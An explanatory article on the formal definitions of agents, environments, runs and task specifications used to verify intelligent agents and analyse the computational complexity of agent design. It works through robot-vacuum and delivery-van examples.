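# Formal definitions of agents, environments and tasks for the verification of intelligent agents

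## What has to be defined before an agent can be verified?

Agent verification is the problem of proving that an agent will carry out its task. An agent here is a program or machine that repeatedly acts on its surroundings, choosing each action based on what has happened so far. The surroundings are its environment, which changes partly because of the agent's actions and partly through causes the agent does not control. The agent, environment and task must all be defined mathematically before anyone can establish whether the agent will succeed whatever the environment does. The choice of definitions also determines how much computation verification takes.

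A robot vacuum cleaner is in a flat with two dirty rooms, a kitchen and a hall. It starts in the kitchen, and its only rule is to clean the room it is in, cross to the other room, and repeat. Will it clean the flat?

Whether a robot following a fixed rule will clean a two-room flat depends on what the model includes and what "clean the flat" means. If the model contains only the robot's position and which rooms are dirty, the robot succeeds in three actions by cleaning one room, crossing to the other and cleaning that. If the model also has a door, the answer depends on whether anyone may shut it. If it has a cat instead of a door, the cat may bring mud into whichever room the robot has just left. Three actions are then still enough if each room has to be clean at some moment, though not necessarily the same moment. But if both rooms have to be clean at once, the cat can prevent this forever.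 With a battery that lasts for only two actions, the robot fails under either definition, with or without the cat.

Goodwin (1993), in *Formalizing Properties of Agents*, concluded that any property of an agent, especially success, has meaning only relative to a task and an environment. To separate the agent from its environment, Goodwin defined the environment as whatever existed before anyone built the agent, and the agent as whatever they added.

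The task must also be defined so that an observer can tell whether the agent has succeeded. Suppose the task is to go outside and find out whether it is raining. An observer can watch the agent go out and get wet and still not know whether it has registered the rain. Goodwin changed the task to require the agent to open its umbrella if it is raining, so that an observer can see success without guessing at the agent's beliefs. An agent that always keeps its umbrella open would pass whenever it rains, so the task should cover dry days too. This approach excludes tasks whose success is wholly internal to the agent until someone finds an outward sign of that success.

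### Verification, design and testing

Verification means checking whether a given agent will succeed at a given task in a given environment. In design, only the environment and the task are given, and the question is whether any successful agent exists. Synthesis also requires a procedure that builds one. *Lecture 2*, a set of slides for the textbook *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems*, calls such a procedure sound if every agent it returns succeeds, and complete if it returns an agent whenever a successful one exists. Soundness alone is not enough, because a procedure that never returns an agent is also sound.

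The answer to the design question can be "no" even when the task looks reasonable. With the cat in the flat, no rule guarantees that both rooms will be clean at once, because the robot has to leave the first room to clean the second, and the cat can then muddy the first. The task is not contradictory, since the robot can easily complete it on a day when the cat sleeps. In *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, Abadi, Lamport and Wolper distinguish specifications that some course of events satisfies from those that a system can enforce. Their example is a register that must eventually hold the value 1. If the environment can act without pause, the system may never get a turn to set the register, so no implementation meets the specification. The specification may become achievable if the environment is assumed to be fair, meaning roughly that it cannot shut the system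 out for ever. Abadi and colleagues treat the problem as a game against the environment, which the system wins if it produces correct behaviour. A specification is realizable when the system has a winning strategy.

Testing means running the agent and watching what it does. One failed trial refutes a claim of guaranteed success, but a string of successes proves it only if the trials cover everything that could happen. If the cat turns up at random on one afternoon in twenty, ten afternoons of trials will miss it about 60 percent of the time. Trying every case is seldom possible. Even in a flat with two rooms, twenty crossings, at each of which the cat either does or does not muddy the room, give 2²⁰ possible histories, a little over a million. A proof can cover all of them together, but it covers only what is in the model, and a tester in a real flat may find a door that the modeller forgot.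 *Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2010) therefore treats formal verification as part of the broader question of how to gain assurance that an agent system will behave appropriately once it is in use.

Runtime verification is a compromise in which a monitor watches the agent as it runs and intervenes when it is about to break a rule. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends it where a proof in advance would take too much computation. The same paper describes a stronger requirement than ordinary verification, the "safety envelope", which guarantees that the system never enters an unsafe state, whatever policy (rule for choosing actions) the agent comes up with. Because this guarantee assumes nothing about how the agent chooses its actions, it has to rest on the mechanism that limits them.

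### Where the question came from

The definitions come from work on ordinary programs. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, observed that the classical approach to correctness dealt with programs that begin, compute something and end. An operating system is supposed to keep running, so its correctness has to be a property of its whole behaviour over time. Pnueli therefore defined a system as a set of states, a relation that links each state to its possible successors, and an initial state. An execution is a sequence of states that follows the relation. Two kinds of property covered most of what programmers wanted to prove. An invariance holds in every state of every execution. For example, two programs never use the same printer at once. An eventuality links one moment to a later one. For example, if a program makes a request, the system eventually grants it. Temporal logic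 is a formal language for such statements, with symbols for "always" and "eventually".

Pnueli remarked that the definition would fit robot-driving programs and even biological systems, but used only programs as examples. The definition has a single transition relation, so it does not distinguish what the program does from what happens to it, as a theory of agents must.

Artificial intelligence researchers approached agents differently. Wooldridge and Jennings's 1990s survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, describes "agent theory" as the attempt to say what agents are, what properties they should have and how to reason formally about those properties. The most widely held view was that an agent is a system whose behaviour is most conveniently explained by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, so much of the theory consisted of logics of belief and intention. In *The Logical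 Modelling of Computational Multi-Agent Systems*, Wooldridge (1992) tried to combine this tradition with Pnueli's and found both inadequate. Most logics of belief assumed perfect reasoners and had little connection to how people build agents, while the temporal models described single program instructions, which was too much detail. Wooldridge therefore defined the agents first, then the legal runs of a system of agents (a run is a record of what each agent believed and did at every moment), and used temporal logic to describe the runs.

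Later work on complexity kept the notion of runs but mostly omitted beliefs. Wooldridge (2000), in *The computational complexity of agent design problems*, used an abstract model of agents and environments to ask whether, given an environment and a task specification, one can construct an agent that will achieve the task there. Wooldridge and Dunne (2001), in *The Computational Complexity of Agent Verification*, asked whether a given agent will do so. Stewart, in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, credits Dunne and Wooldridge with the only complexity-theoretic studies of such problems up to that point, although researchers had studied similar questions at length in automated planning and in model checking (the mechanical checking of a system's possible executions against a formula). According to Stewart, the agent problems differed in that the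 environment's next move may depend on the entire history, and the same history and action may have several possible outcomes.

### How to measure the difficulty of a question

Once the agent, the environment and the task are defined mathematically, a computer can in principle work on the verification question, and we can ask how long it will need. Complexity theory studies this for decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions about an input. For example, "Given a map of one-way streets and two junctions, is there a route from one to the other?" is a decision problem, and each particular map with its two junctions is an instance of it. The theory measures how the work grows with the size *n* of the instance, in the worst case. The main distinction is between polynomial growth, such as *n*², and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. When *n* is 50, *n*² is 2,500 steps and 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵, which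 would take thirteen days at a billion steps per second. When *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000 steps, while 2ⁿ steps would take forty trillion years at the same speed.

To compare the difficulty of two problems, one looks for a reduction, a quick translation that turns every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. For example, the problem of whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match can be translated into a problem about logical formulas. Each country gets three true-or-false variables ("France is red", "France is green", "France is blue"), and the formula requires that every country has a colour and no two neighbours share one. Some setting of the variables makes the formula true exactly when such a colouring exists. Anyone who can solve the formula problem can therefore solve map colouring, so map colouring is no harder, apart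 from the work of translating. To show that a new problem is hard, one has to translate a known hard problem *into* it.

A problem is hard for a class of problems if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. A complete problem is thus as difficult as any in its class, and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all the others.

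| Class | What puts a problem in the class | A complete problem |
|---|---|---|
| NL | A search by guessing can answer it with a tiny, logarithmic amount of memory | Is there a route from A to B along one-way streets? |
| P | An algorithm answers it in polynomial time | Does this logic circuit output 1 on these inputs? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check | Does some setting of the variables make this formula true? (SAT) |
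| coNP | Every "no" has a short counterexample that is quick to check | Does every setting make this formula true? |
| Σ₂ | The question has the form "is there an *x* such that for all *y* …?" | Can one fix half the variables so that the formula is true however the rest turn out? |
| Π₂ | The question has the form "for all *x*, is there a *y* such that …?" | However half the variables turn out, can one set the rest to make the formula true? |
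| PSPACE | An algorithm answers it in polynomial memory, however long it takes | The same kind of question, with "there is" and "for all" alternating through all the variables |
| EXPTIME | An algorithm answers it in exponential time | Does this program stop within *k* steps, where *k* is a number written in digits? |

NL allows a machine very little memory. On a map with a million junctions, a machine that guesses a route one street at a time only has to store the current junction and the number of steps taken, each about twenty bits. Reductions between problems this easy must also be restricted, because a reduction allowed polynomial time could solve the problem itself and write down the answer. Stewart's completeness results all use reductions that run in logarithmic memory.

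Σ₂ and Π₂ belong to the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes whose first rung is NP ("there is") and coNP ("for all"). Each further rung adds one more change between the two phrases. Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003), in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, use the second rung in this form: an instance *w* has the answer "yes" exactly when

$$\exists x\ \forall y\ \ R(w,x,y),$$

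where *R* is a condition that a computer can check in polynomial time. The order of the two phrases makes a real difference. Let *x* and *y* each be true or false, and let the condition be that they differ. For every *y* there is an *x* that differs from it. But there is no single *x* that differs from every *y*. Whoever picks *x* does well if *y* is already on the table and badly if *x* has to come first.

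If the number of alternations between "there is" and "for every" can grow with the input, the resulting class is PSPACE. Such a problem resembles a game in which there is a move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is another move for White, and so on to the end. Thirty true-or-false moves give about a billion ways to play. A program can check them one at a time, reusing the same memory, if it stores only the current line of play and the results so far for each move in it. The memory it needs therefore grows polynomially with the number of moves, but the time grows exponentially.

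Every problem in NL is also in P, every problem in P is in both NP and coNP, and the chain continues through the polynomial hierarchy and PSPACE to EXPTIME. Mathematicians have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P, but not that NP or even PSPACE is. So when complexity theorists call an NP-complete problem intractable, they mean that nobody has a polynomial-time method for it and few expect one. Stewart goes further, taking NP-completeness to mean that general instances cannot be solved in practice. He acknowledges that SAT solvers can handle quite sizeable formulas, but says such methods cannot handle PSPACE-complete problems. This seems too strong, because completeness concerns the worst case as inputs grow, and the instance an engineer needs to solve may be easy. The lecture slides *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning* make the milder claim that there are big practical differences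 between NP or coNP and PSPACE.

Some problems are outside all these classes. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however much time and memory it has. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Running the program can show that it stops, but no amount of waiting can show that it never will. Undecidability matters for agents because researchers often describe an environment by a program that computes what may happen next, and want that program to run in polynomial time. Stewart points out that whether an arbitrary program does so is also undecidable. The remedy is to give each program a number *k* and stop it after *n*ᵏ + *k* steps on an input of length *n*.

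## How are environments, agents and runs defined?

The usual model of an agent splits Pnueli's single transition relation into two functions. One gives the action the agent takes, and the other gives the states that may follow. A designer can change the agent's function but not the environment's.

### The environment

Laurence and colleagues define an environment as a list of four things:

$$Env=\langle E,\ e_0,\ Ac,\ \tau\rangle$$

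*E* is a finite set of states. For the robot vacuum cleaner, a state could be the robot's position and a list of the dirty rooms. The environment starts in the initial state *e*₀, a member of *E*. *Ac* is a finite set of actions, such as "clean" and "cross". The state transformer function τ (tau) gives the states that may come next. Because *E* and *Ac* are finite, a modeller has to divide continuous quantities such as temperature into steps.

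A run is a record of what has happened so far, with states and actions alternating:

$$r = s_0\ a_0\ s_1\ a_1\ s_2\ \cdots\ a_{u-1}\ s_u$$

Here *s*₀ is the initial state *e*₀, each later *s*ᵢ is some state in *E*, and *a*ᵢ is the action that the agent took in *s*ᵢ. The state transformer function takes a run and an action and returns a set of states:

$$\tau:\ \mathcal{R}\times Ac\ \to\ \wp(E)$$

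The symbol 𝓡 stands for the set of runs, and ℘(*E*) for the set of all subsets of *E*. So τ(*r*, *a*) is the set of states that may follow if the agent performs action *a* after run *r*. The outcome is certain if this set has one member and uncertain if it has several.

This looks circular, since τ takes runs as its input and also determines which runs are possible. The way out is to define τ on every alternating sequence that starts with *e*₀, including sequences that could never occur, which Stewart calls "potential runs". The real runs then follow, one action at a time:

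$$R_0=\{e_0\},\qquad R_{k+1}=\{\,r\,a\,e\ :\ r\in R_k,\ a\in Ac,\ e\in\tau(r,a)\,\}$$

The initial state on its own is a run, and adding an action and one of its possible results to a run gives a longer run. A run has terminated when no action has a possible result, that is, when τ(*r*, *a*) is empty for every action *a*.

If τ(*r*, *a*) is empty for only some of the actions, those actions are impossible at that point. Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of buying a Ferrari, which fails if the agent has too little money. A modeller can represent this with an empty set, which makes the purchase unavailable, or have τ return the current state, so that the agent tries to buy the car and nothing changes. Proofs that use the empty set rely on the agent never attempting the purchase, whereas proofs that use the current state must also cover an agent that keeps trying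 forever.

In this model the environment changes only after an action, so if a robot has to stand still while a cat walks past, standing still must be one of its actions. The course notes *Logic for Multiagent Systems* (Leuştean, 2024) include an action called *null*, in which the agent does nothing. But in those notes a run also ends when the agent chooses *null*, so a robot that waits and then carries on needs a separate "wait" action.

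### Why τ returns a set

An agent has at best partial control of its surroundings. As Wooldridge puts it, the same action performed twice in apparently identical circumstances may have entirely different effects. A thermostat that switches on the heating usually warms the room, but it may not if someone has left the door open. The circumstances look identical only because the modelled state leaves out the door. Adding the door to the state would make the effect of the heating certain again, but people open and close doors when they like, so the uncertainty would move to the door. Wooldridge also repeats an observation by Russell and Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, that a sufficiently complex environment may as well be non-deterministic even if it is really deterministic.

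The set contains no probabilities. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in their course slides, call an environment "stochastic" only if its outcomes have been assigned probabilities. Without probabilities, the model records only that the cat may come, so a guarantee has to hold on the days when it does, however rare they are. The modeller doesn't have to estimate how often the cat comes, but an agent that fails once in a million runs gets the same verdict as one that fails every time.

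### The agent

An agent is a function from runs to actions:

$$Ag:\ \mathcal{R}\to Ac$$

Given everything that has happened so far, it returns the next action. The agent and the environment together determine a set of runs, written 𝓡(*Ag*, *Env*). A run *s*₀ *a*₀ *s*₁ … *s*ᵤ belongs to this set if *s*₀ is *e*₀ and, at every step *i* before the end,

$$a_i = Ag(s_0\,a_0\cdots s_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{i+1}\in\tau(s_0\,a_0\cdots s_i,\ a_i)$$

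The left side uses an equals sign because the agent's rule determines one action, while the right side uses a membership sign because τ gives a set of possible states.

The agent is deterministic even though the environment is not. One reason is that the agent is the thing under examination. Its designer has written its rule and can know what it prescribes, whereas nobody has written a rule for the cat. Another is that whenever a non-deterministic agent is guaranteed to succeed, some deterministic agent is too. Suppose an agent may choose among several actions after a run, perhaps by tossing a coin, and succeeds on every run whichever it chooses. Fixing one of the permitted actions after each run gives a deterministic agent. The original agent could have had any of this agent's runs, so the new agent succeeds on all of them. Someone who wants to verify a program that does toss coins can put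 the coin in the environment and let τ return "heads" and "tails" as possible next states.

Wooldridge's chapter defines an agent as a function of past states alone, while Leuştean's notes also include past actions. The two definitions are equivalent for a deterministic agent, because its rule and the past states determine its past actions.

### An environment with four possible agents

The definitions are easier to follow in an environment small enough to work through completely. This one has six states, *e*₀ to *e*₅, and two actions, α and β:

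$$\tau(e_0,\alpha)=\{e_1,e_2\}$$

$$\tau(e_1,\alpha)=\tau(e_2,\alpha)=\{e_3\}$$

$$\tau(e_3,\alpha)=\{e_4\},\qquad \tau(e_3,\beta)=\{e_5\}$$

Every other combination gives the empty set. (The formulas have a state where the definition has a run, because in this environment only the last state matters.)

A delivery van, for example, starts at a depot, *e*₀. Action α means "drive on" and β means "turn off". When the van leaves the depot, a dispatcher sends it either to a bay with crates for the north, *e*₁, or to a bay with crates for the south, *e*₂. From either bay, the road leads to the same fork, *e*₃. Driving on takes the van to the northern warehouse, *e*₄, and turning off takes it to the southern one, *e*₅. The state includes only the van's location, so at the fork it doesn't show which crates are on board.

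Until the fork, the van has only one possible action at each step. At the fork it has two, and it may have arrived there with either of two histories, *e*₀ α *e*₁ α *e*₃ or *e*₀ α *e*₂ α *e*₃. An agent is a function of the whole run, so it can act differently in the two cases. Two choices after each of two histories make four agents:

| Agent | Action at *e*₃ after *e*₁ | Action at *e*₃ after *e*₂ | Where the northern crate ends up | Where the southern crate ends up |
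|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ag*₁ | α | α | *e*₄ (north) | *e*₄ (north) |
| *Ag*₂ | α | β | *e*₄ (north) | *e*₅ (south) |
| *Ag*₃ | β | α | *e*₅ (south) | *e*₄ (north) |
| *Ag*₄ | β | β | *e*₅ (south) | *e*₅ (south) |

*Ag*₂ delivers every crate correctly and *Ag*₃ delivers every crate to the wrong warehouse. *Ag*₁ and *Ag*₄ are reactive agents because they ignore the past. Each of the four agents has two terminated runs, because no agent can influence the dispatcher.

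Four is the number of ways to behave in this environment, not the number of programs, because two programs may differ only in what they would do after a sequence that can never occur, such as arriving at the fork straight from the depot. Wooldridge calls two agents behaviourally equivalent with respect to an environment if they have the same set of runs in it, and behaviourally equivalent without qualification if this holds in every environment. Two programs that are equivalent in one environment and pass there may therefore differ in another, where one passes and the other fails.

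Verifying one of these agents requires checking two runs, but finding out whether any agent is suitable may require considering all four. The difference grows quickly if the van makes several trips in a row, returning to the depot each time. Over five trips the dispatcher can make 2⁵ = 32 series of choices, so verifying one agent requires checking 32 runs. The van can reach a fork with any of 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 loading histories, and it has two possible actions after each, so there are 2⁶² agents, or more than four billion billion.

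### What the agent can observe and remember

So far the agent has known the whole run. A real van may have no way of telling the bays apart. Wooldridge adds this by splitting the agent's function into perceiving and deciding:

$$see:\ E\to Per,\qquad action:\ Per^{*}\to Ac$$

*Per* is the set of percepts, the possible readings of the agent's sensors, and *Per*\* is the set of finite sequences of percepts. The function *see* maps each state to a percept, and *action* maps the sequence of percepts so far to an action. If *see* gives the same percept for two states, the agent cannot distinguish them. In Wooldridge's thermostat example, the environment has four states, defined by whether the temperature is OK and whether John Major is Prime Minister. The thermostat has only two percepts, "too cold" and "temperature OK", so it cannot distinguish states that differ only in whether Major is Prime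 Minister. This does not matter here, because the heating does not depend on that difference.

If *see*(*e*₁) = *see*(*e*₂), both histories give the same sequence of percepts at the fork, so the van must do the same thing after both. This leaves only *Ag*₁ and *Ag*₄, each of which takes one of the two crates to the wrong place. The roads, the dispatcher and the task have not changed, but no agent can now guarantee correct deliveries. A model that omits *see* assumes perfect sensors, so an agent that is possible in the model may be impossible to build with the sensors available.

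A sequence of percepts also grows without limit, and few real machines store all of it. Wooldridge therefore gives the agent a set *I* of internal states and a function that updates them:

$$next:\ I\times Per\to I,\qquad action:\ I\to Ac$$

The agent begins in some internal state *i*₀. It observes the environment, uses *next* to combine the percept with its internal state, performs the action that *action* gives for the new internal state, and repeats. With sensors that can tell the bays apart, the van can carry out *Ag*₂ with five internal states. One is for the depot, and two are for the bays, "loaded for the north" and "loaded for the south". At the fork, *next* turns these two into "at the fork, for the north" and "at the fork, for the south". The function *action* returns β for "at the fork, for the south" and α for the other four states.

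Wooldridge notes that agents with internal states are no more powerful than agents defined directly on histories, because for every agent with internal states there is a function on histories that gives the same behaviour. He adds that the two kinds have the same expressive power, but an agent with internal states can imitate every function on histories only if its sensors distinguish all the environment's states and it has as many internal states as there are histories to tell apart. For example, an agent that has to act on every trip whose number is prime, for as long as it runs, cannot do so with a finite set *I* of internal states unless the environment does some of the counting for it. If the runs have a maximum length, a finite *I* is always enough, although it may have to be very large.

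Writing down the agent raises the same difficulty. Laurence and colleagues point out that a successful agent's program may be exponentially long in the number of states and actions, unless someone finds a concise way to express what the agent does after each run. So proving that a suitable function exists does not show that anyone could build the agent.

### Choices about the environment

An environment is deterministic if τ(*r*, *a*) never has more than one member. If the dispatcher always sends the van to the northern bay, then τ(*e*₀, α) = {*e*₁}, and the van reaches the fork with only one history. This leaves two agents, each with a single terminated run, so we can verify either agent by following its run from start to finish. In a deterministic environment, the agent could act without observing the environment, since it can calculate every state in advance.

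An environment is history-independent (sometimes called "Markovian") if τ(*r*, *a*) depends only on the action and the last state of *r*. The van's environment is history-independent even though *Ag*₂ and *Ag*₃ use the history to decide what to do, because the definition concerns how the environment responds to actions, not how the agent chooses them. The environment would be history-dependent if southern crates were too heavy for the bridge on the northern road. Then α would be possible at the fork after *e*₁ but not after *e*₂, although the state is *e*₃ in both cases.

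Definitions differ on what determines the next states. In Wooldridge's chapter, they depend only on the current state and the action, while Leuştean, Stewart, and Laurence and colleagues all let them depend on the whole run. A result from one definition may therefore not hold under another.

A modeller can always remove history-dependence by putting more information into the state. For the heavy crates, splitting *e*₃ into "at the fork with a northern crate" and "at the fork with a southern crate" is enough, and raises the number of states from six to seven. The increase is larger in an example from Laurence and colleagues, where the environment has six states and four actions, and the agent may not perform any action twice. This environment becomes history-independent only if the state includes the set of actions already used. Four actions have 2⁴ = 16 such sets, so there may be as many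 as 96 states. With 30 actions there could be more than six billion. Whether an environment is history-dependent therefore depends partly on how the modeller defines its states, but a method that is fast relative to the number of states may be useless once the state includes the history.

This choice also affects how τ can be written down. For a history-independent environment, an explicit encoding is enough, which is a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. The van's table has twelve entries. For a history-dependent environment, the table needs entries for whole runs. With six states and two actions, there are 12¹², or about nine trillion, alternating sequences of twelve states and twelve actions. Laurence and colleagues instead describe τ by a program that receives a run, an action and a candidate state, and accepts if that state may come next. Running the program once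 for each state in *E* gives the whole set τ(*r*, *a*). This is called a succinct encoding, because a short program can stand for a very large table.

An environment is bounded if no run can exceed a stated number of actions. Every run in the van's environment ends after three actions, so a bound of three changes nothing. A bound of two would cut every run off at the fork, and all four agents would have the same runs. The choice of bound therefore determines which differences between agents can count. In a bounded environment, a complete run is one that has either terminated or reached the bound. Judging whether an agent has reached a goal requires complete runs, because the initial state is also a run, and few agents have reached their goal at that point.

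Stewart justifies bounds on the practical ground that people usually want results within a reasonable time. An internet search, for instance, should soon establish whether the data is there. This reason is weaker when the agent has to avoid something, since a web crawler should never get access to data for which it has no clearance. But Stewart points out that without any bound, design problems of this kind are undecidable in general. As a compromise, he also considers runs of up to 2ᵇ actions, where *b* is the stated bound. If *b* is 50 and the agent acts once a second, such a run could last about 36 million years.

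### When a definition does not work

Wooldridge and Dunne originally considered only environments in which every run finishes within a number of actions "polynomial in the size of |*A*|×|*E*|", meaning the number of actions times the number of states. Stewart objected that this "does not actually make sense". "Polynomial" describes how one quantity grows with another over an infinite series of cases, but a single environment has only one size and one longest run. For example, if |*A*|×|*E*| is 12 and the longest run has 4,096 actions, that length is 2¹², which looks exponential, but it is also less than 12⁴, which looks polynomial. Some polynomial is large enough to bound any finite run, so the condition excludes no environment whose longest run is finite.

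Stewart repairs the definition by stating the bound *b* as a separate number in the description of the environment. He defines the size of a bounded environment as |*E*| + |*A*| + |τ| + *b*, where |τ| is the length of the program for τ. The size includes the value of *b* rather than its number of digits. If only the digits counted, a seven-digit bound would permit a run of a million actions, and writing out one run could take exponentially longer than reading the problem. Stewart reports that the older proofs essentially still hold with the new definition, so the mistake in the old one had little effect on the results.

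Laurence and colleagues avoid the problem in another way. Unless they state otherwise, they judge an agent after exactly |*E*|×|*Ac*| actions, or earlier if the run has terminated. For the van, the limit is 6 × 2 = 12 actions. This limit is well defined, but it ties the length of runs to the number of states. An environment with three states and two actions could never have a run of more than six actions. With a separate *b*, runs can be long even when the states are few, which allows Stewart to ask whether a small number of states makes an agent easier to design. Stewart also measures length by counting only actions, while Laurence and colleagues count states as well, so the van's journey to a warehouse has length three for him and seven for them.

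The program for τ also needs care, because whether a program runs in polynomial time is undecidable. Stewart cites Rice's theorem for this, but that theorem is about what programs compute, not how long they take. A direct proof uses the halting problem. Given any program *P* and input *x*, we can build a program *M* that, on an input of length *n*, runs *P* on *x* for *n* steps. If *P* has not stopped by then, *M* stops at once. If *P* has stopped, *M* runs for another 2ⁿ steps before stopping. So *M* runs in polynomial time exactly when *P* never stops on *x*, and a method for recognising polynomial-time programs would solve the halting problem.

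The clock that Stewart attaches to each program avoids this problem. Every polynomial-time program can finish within some such clock, so the clocks exclude no environment he wanted to include. Laurence and colleagues similarly rule out a next state if the program checking it does not finish in time. This makes every description valid, but a slow program then describes a different environment from the one its author intended. For example, if the program takes too long to work out that the cat may muddy the kitchen, the muddy kitchen is left out of the possible next states, and a proof that the robot succeeds will be correct for a flat without that danger. The modeller would get no warning of this mistake from the formalism.

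The definitions also differ on when an agent may stop. Laurence and colleagues let it stop only when no action is possible. Stewart lets it stop at any point by returning a special symbol in place of an action. Under his convention, the van's environment has seventeen agents instead of four. One never leaves the depot. Each of the others drives to a bay and has four options for each of the two bays: it can stop there, or continue to the fork and then stop, drive on or turn off. This gives sixteen combinations.

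If a task only requires avoiding certain bad states, and the depot is not one of them, an agent that never leaves the depot succeeds. Taken literally, Stewart's definition therefore makes it trivial to design agents for such tasks, because an agent that does nothing always passes. He cannot have meant it literally, because he goes on to prove that this design problem is hard. The remedy is to forbid stopping while some action is still possible. Even then, an agent might get the same effect as stopping by choosing an impossible action. Laurence and colleagues noticed this in one of their own proofs and fixed it by making every such action lead to a bad state.

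Agents that never stop raise the opposite problem. Leuştean's notes define a run as a finite sequence and include in 𝓡(*Ag*, *Env*) only runs that have ended, but they also describe the interaction between agent and environment as usually ongoing and non-terminating. An agent that goes on for ever has no run that has ended, so its set of runs is empty. It then counts as succeeding on every run, whatever the task, because there is no run on which it fails. A robot that drives into the same wall for ever would therefore pass verification. Wooldridge's chapter avoids this by letting non-terminating agents have infinite histories. The problem does not occur in a bounded environment, because the robot's run is complete after *b* actions.

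## What is a task, and when has an agent succeeded?

The delivery van's four agents take the crates to different warehouses, but nothing in the environment makes one result better than another. A dispatcher who wants correct deliveries would choose *Ag*₂, and a saboteur would choose *Ag*₃. These preferences belong in the task specification, which can either score each outcome or only classify it as a success or failure.

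### Scores

A utility function gives each state a number according to how good it is:

$$u:\ E\to\mathbb{R}$$

A run passes through several states, so scoring it requires choosing how to combine their values. Wooldridge lists the minimum, maximum, sum and average as candidates, and these can rank runs differently. For example, a run through states worth 4, 4 and 4 has a higher minimum and sum than a run through states worth 0 and 9, but a lower maximum and average.

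Wooldridge objects that scoring states makes a long-term view hard to specify. Arriving at the northern warehouse is good if the van carries a northern crate and bad if it carries a southern one, but the state is *e*₄ in both cases and can have only one utility. Scoring whole runs, with *u*: 𝓡 → ℝ, solves this because the run through *e*₁ and *e*₄ can get 1 while the run through *e*₂ and *e*₄ gets 0.

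Some tasks have an obvious measure of success. In the Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear at random, an agent earns points by pushing tiles into the holes, so a run's utility could be the share of holes filled. Wooldridge objects that for most tasks it is unclear where the utilities would come from. People do not think in utilities and find it hard to formulate tasks that way.

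Decision theory has a partial answer. Suppose the dispatcher gives a punctual delivery utility 1 and a lost crate utility 0. If the dispatcher is indifferent between a certain late delivery and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of punctual delivery and a 30 percent chance of loss, a late delivery has utility 0.7. These numbers only record preferences. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points out that two utility functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they express the same preferences. But the dispatcher still has to make such comparisons for every kind of run that matters, which may be harder than describing the task.

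### Success or failure

A predicate task specification gives each run only a 1 for success or a 0 for failure:

$$\Psi:\ \mathcal{R}\to\{0,1\}$$

Wooldridge calls the pair ⟨*Env*, Ψ⟩ a task environment. An agent succeeds in it if Ψ(*r*) = 1 for every complete run *r* of the agent in *Env*.

Defining a task as a predicate that an agent either satisfies or fails suits verification, because a proof also either succeeds or fails, but it loses degrees of success. If the Tileworld task is to fill at least 80 percent of the holes, an agent that fills 79 percent fails just as an idle one does. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. A task that is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves its starting square.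 This matters most when no agent can succeed, because a designer then cannot use the predicate to choose between agents.

### Achievement, maintenance and their combinations

An achievement task has a set *G* of goal states, and the agent has to reach at least one of them, no matter which. A maintenance task has a set *B* of bad states, all of which the agent has to avoid. Laurence and colleagues write the two guarantees as

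$$\forall r\in C(Ag,Env)\ \ \exists g\in G:\ g\text{ occurs in }r$$

$$\forall r\in C(Ag,Env)\ \ \forall b\in B:\ b\text{ does not occur in }r$$

where *C*(*Ag*, *Env*) is the set of the agent's complete runs. If *G* and *B* are the same set, every single run passes exactly one of the two tests. The guarantees are not opposites in this way. The dispatcher sends the van through the northern bay on some runs and not on others, so no agent can guarantee to visit *e*₁ and none can guarantee to avoid it.

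Laurence and colleagues also use a logical formula to combine such tasks. The modeller assigns each state to at most one variable. At the end of a complete run, a variable is true if the run visited at least one of its states, and false otherwise. The run succeeds if these values make the formula true. The formula *x* is an achievement task, and ¬*x* ("not *x*") is a maintenance task.

For the robot vacuum cleaner, let *x* stand for the states in which only the kitchen is clean, *y* for those with only the hall clean, and *z* for those with both clean. The task of having both rooms clean at once is *z*, and the task of having each room clean at some moment is *z* ∨ (*x* ∧ *y*), where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The third variable is necessary because a state with two clean rooms cannot belong to both *x* and *y*.

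Wooldridge and Dunne (2000), in *Optimistic and Disjunctive Agent Design Problems*, study two kinds of task. In a combined task, *x* ∧ ¬*y*, the agent has to reach a goal *x* and avoid a danger *y*. A disjunctive task offers several goals, each with its own condition to maintain, for example (*x*₁ ∧ ¬*y*₁) ∨ (*x*₂ ∧ ¬*y*₂). The agent may achieve different goals on different runs. For instance, *Ag*₂ can guarantee that it will reach one of the two warehouses, but not which one.

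### Three standards of success

Suppose an inspector rides in the van and has to see one northern site and one southern site. Bays and warehouses both count as sites. The task is *x* ∧ *y*, where *x* is true if the van visits *e*₁ or *e*₄, and *y* is true if it visits *e*₂ or *e*₅. The probabilities in this table assume that the dispatcher chooses the two bays equally often.

| Agent | Run through *e*₁ | Run through *e*₂ | Succeeds on every run? | Succeeds on at least one run? | Probability of success |
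|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ag*₁ | ends at *e*₄: failure | ends at *e*₄: success | no | yes | 1/2 |
| *Ag*₂ | ends at *e*₄: failure | ends at *e*₅: failure | no | no | 0 |
| *Ag*₃ | ends at *e*₅: success | ends at *e*₄: success | yes | yes | 1 |
| *Ag*₄ | ends at *e*₅: success | ends at *e*₅: failure | no | yes | 1/2 |

Only *Ag*₃, which takes every crate to the wrong warehouse, can guarantee success in the inspector's task. *Ag*₂, which delivers every crate correctly, never completes it.

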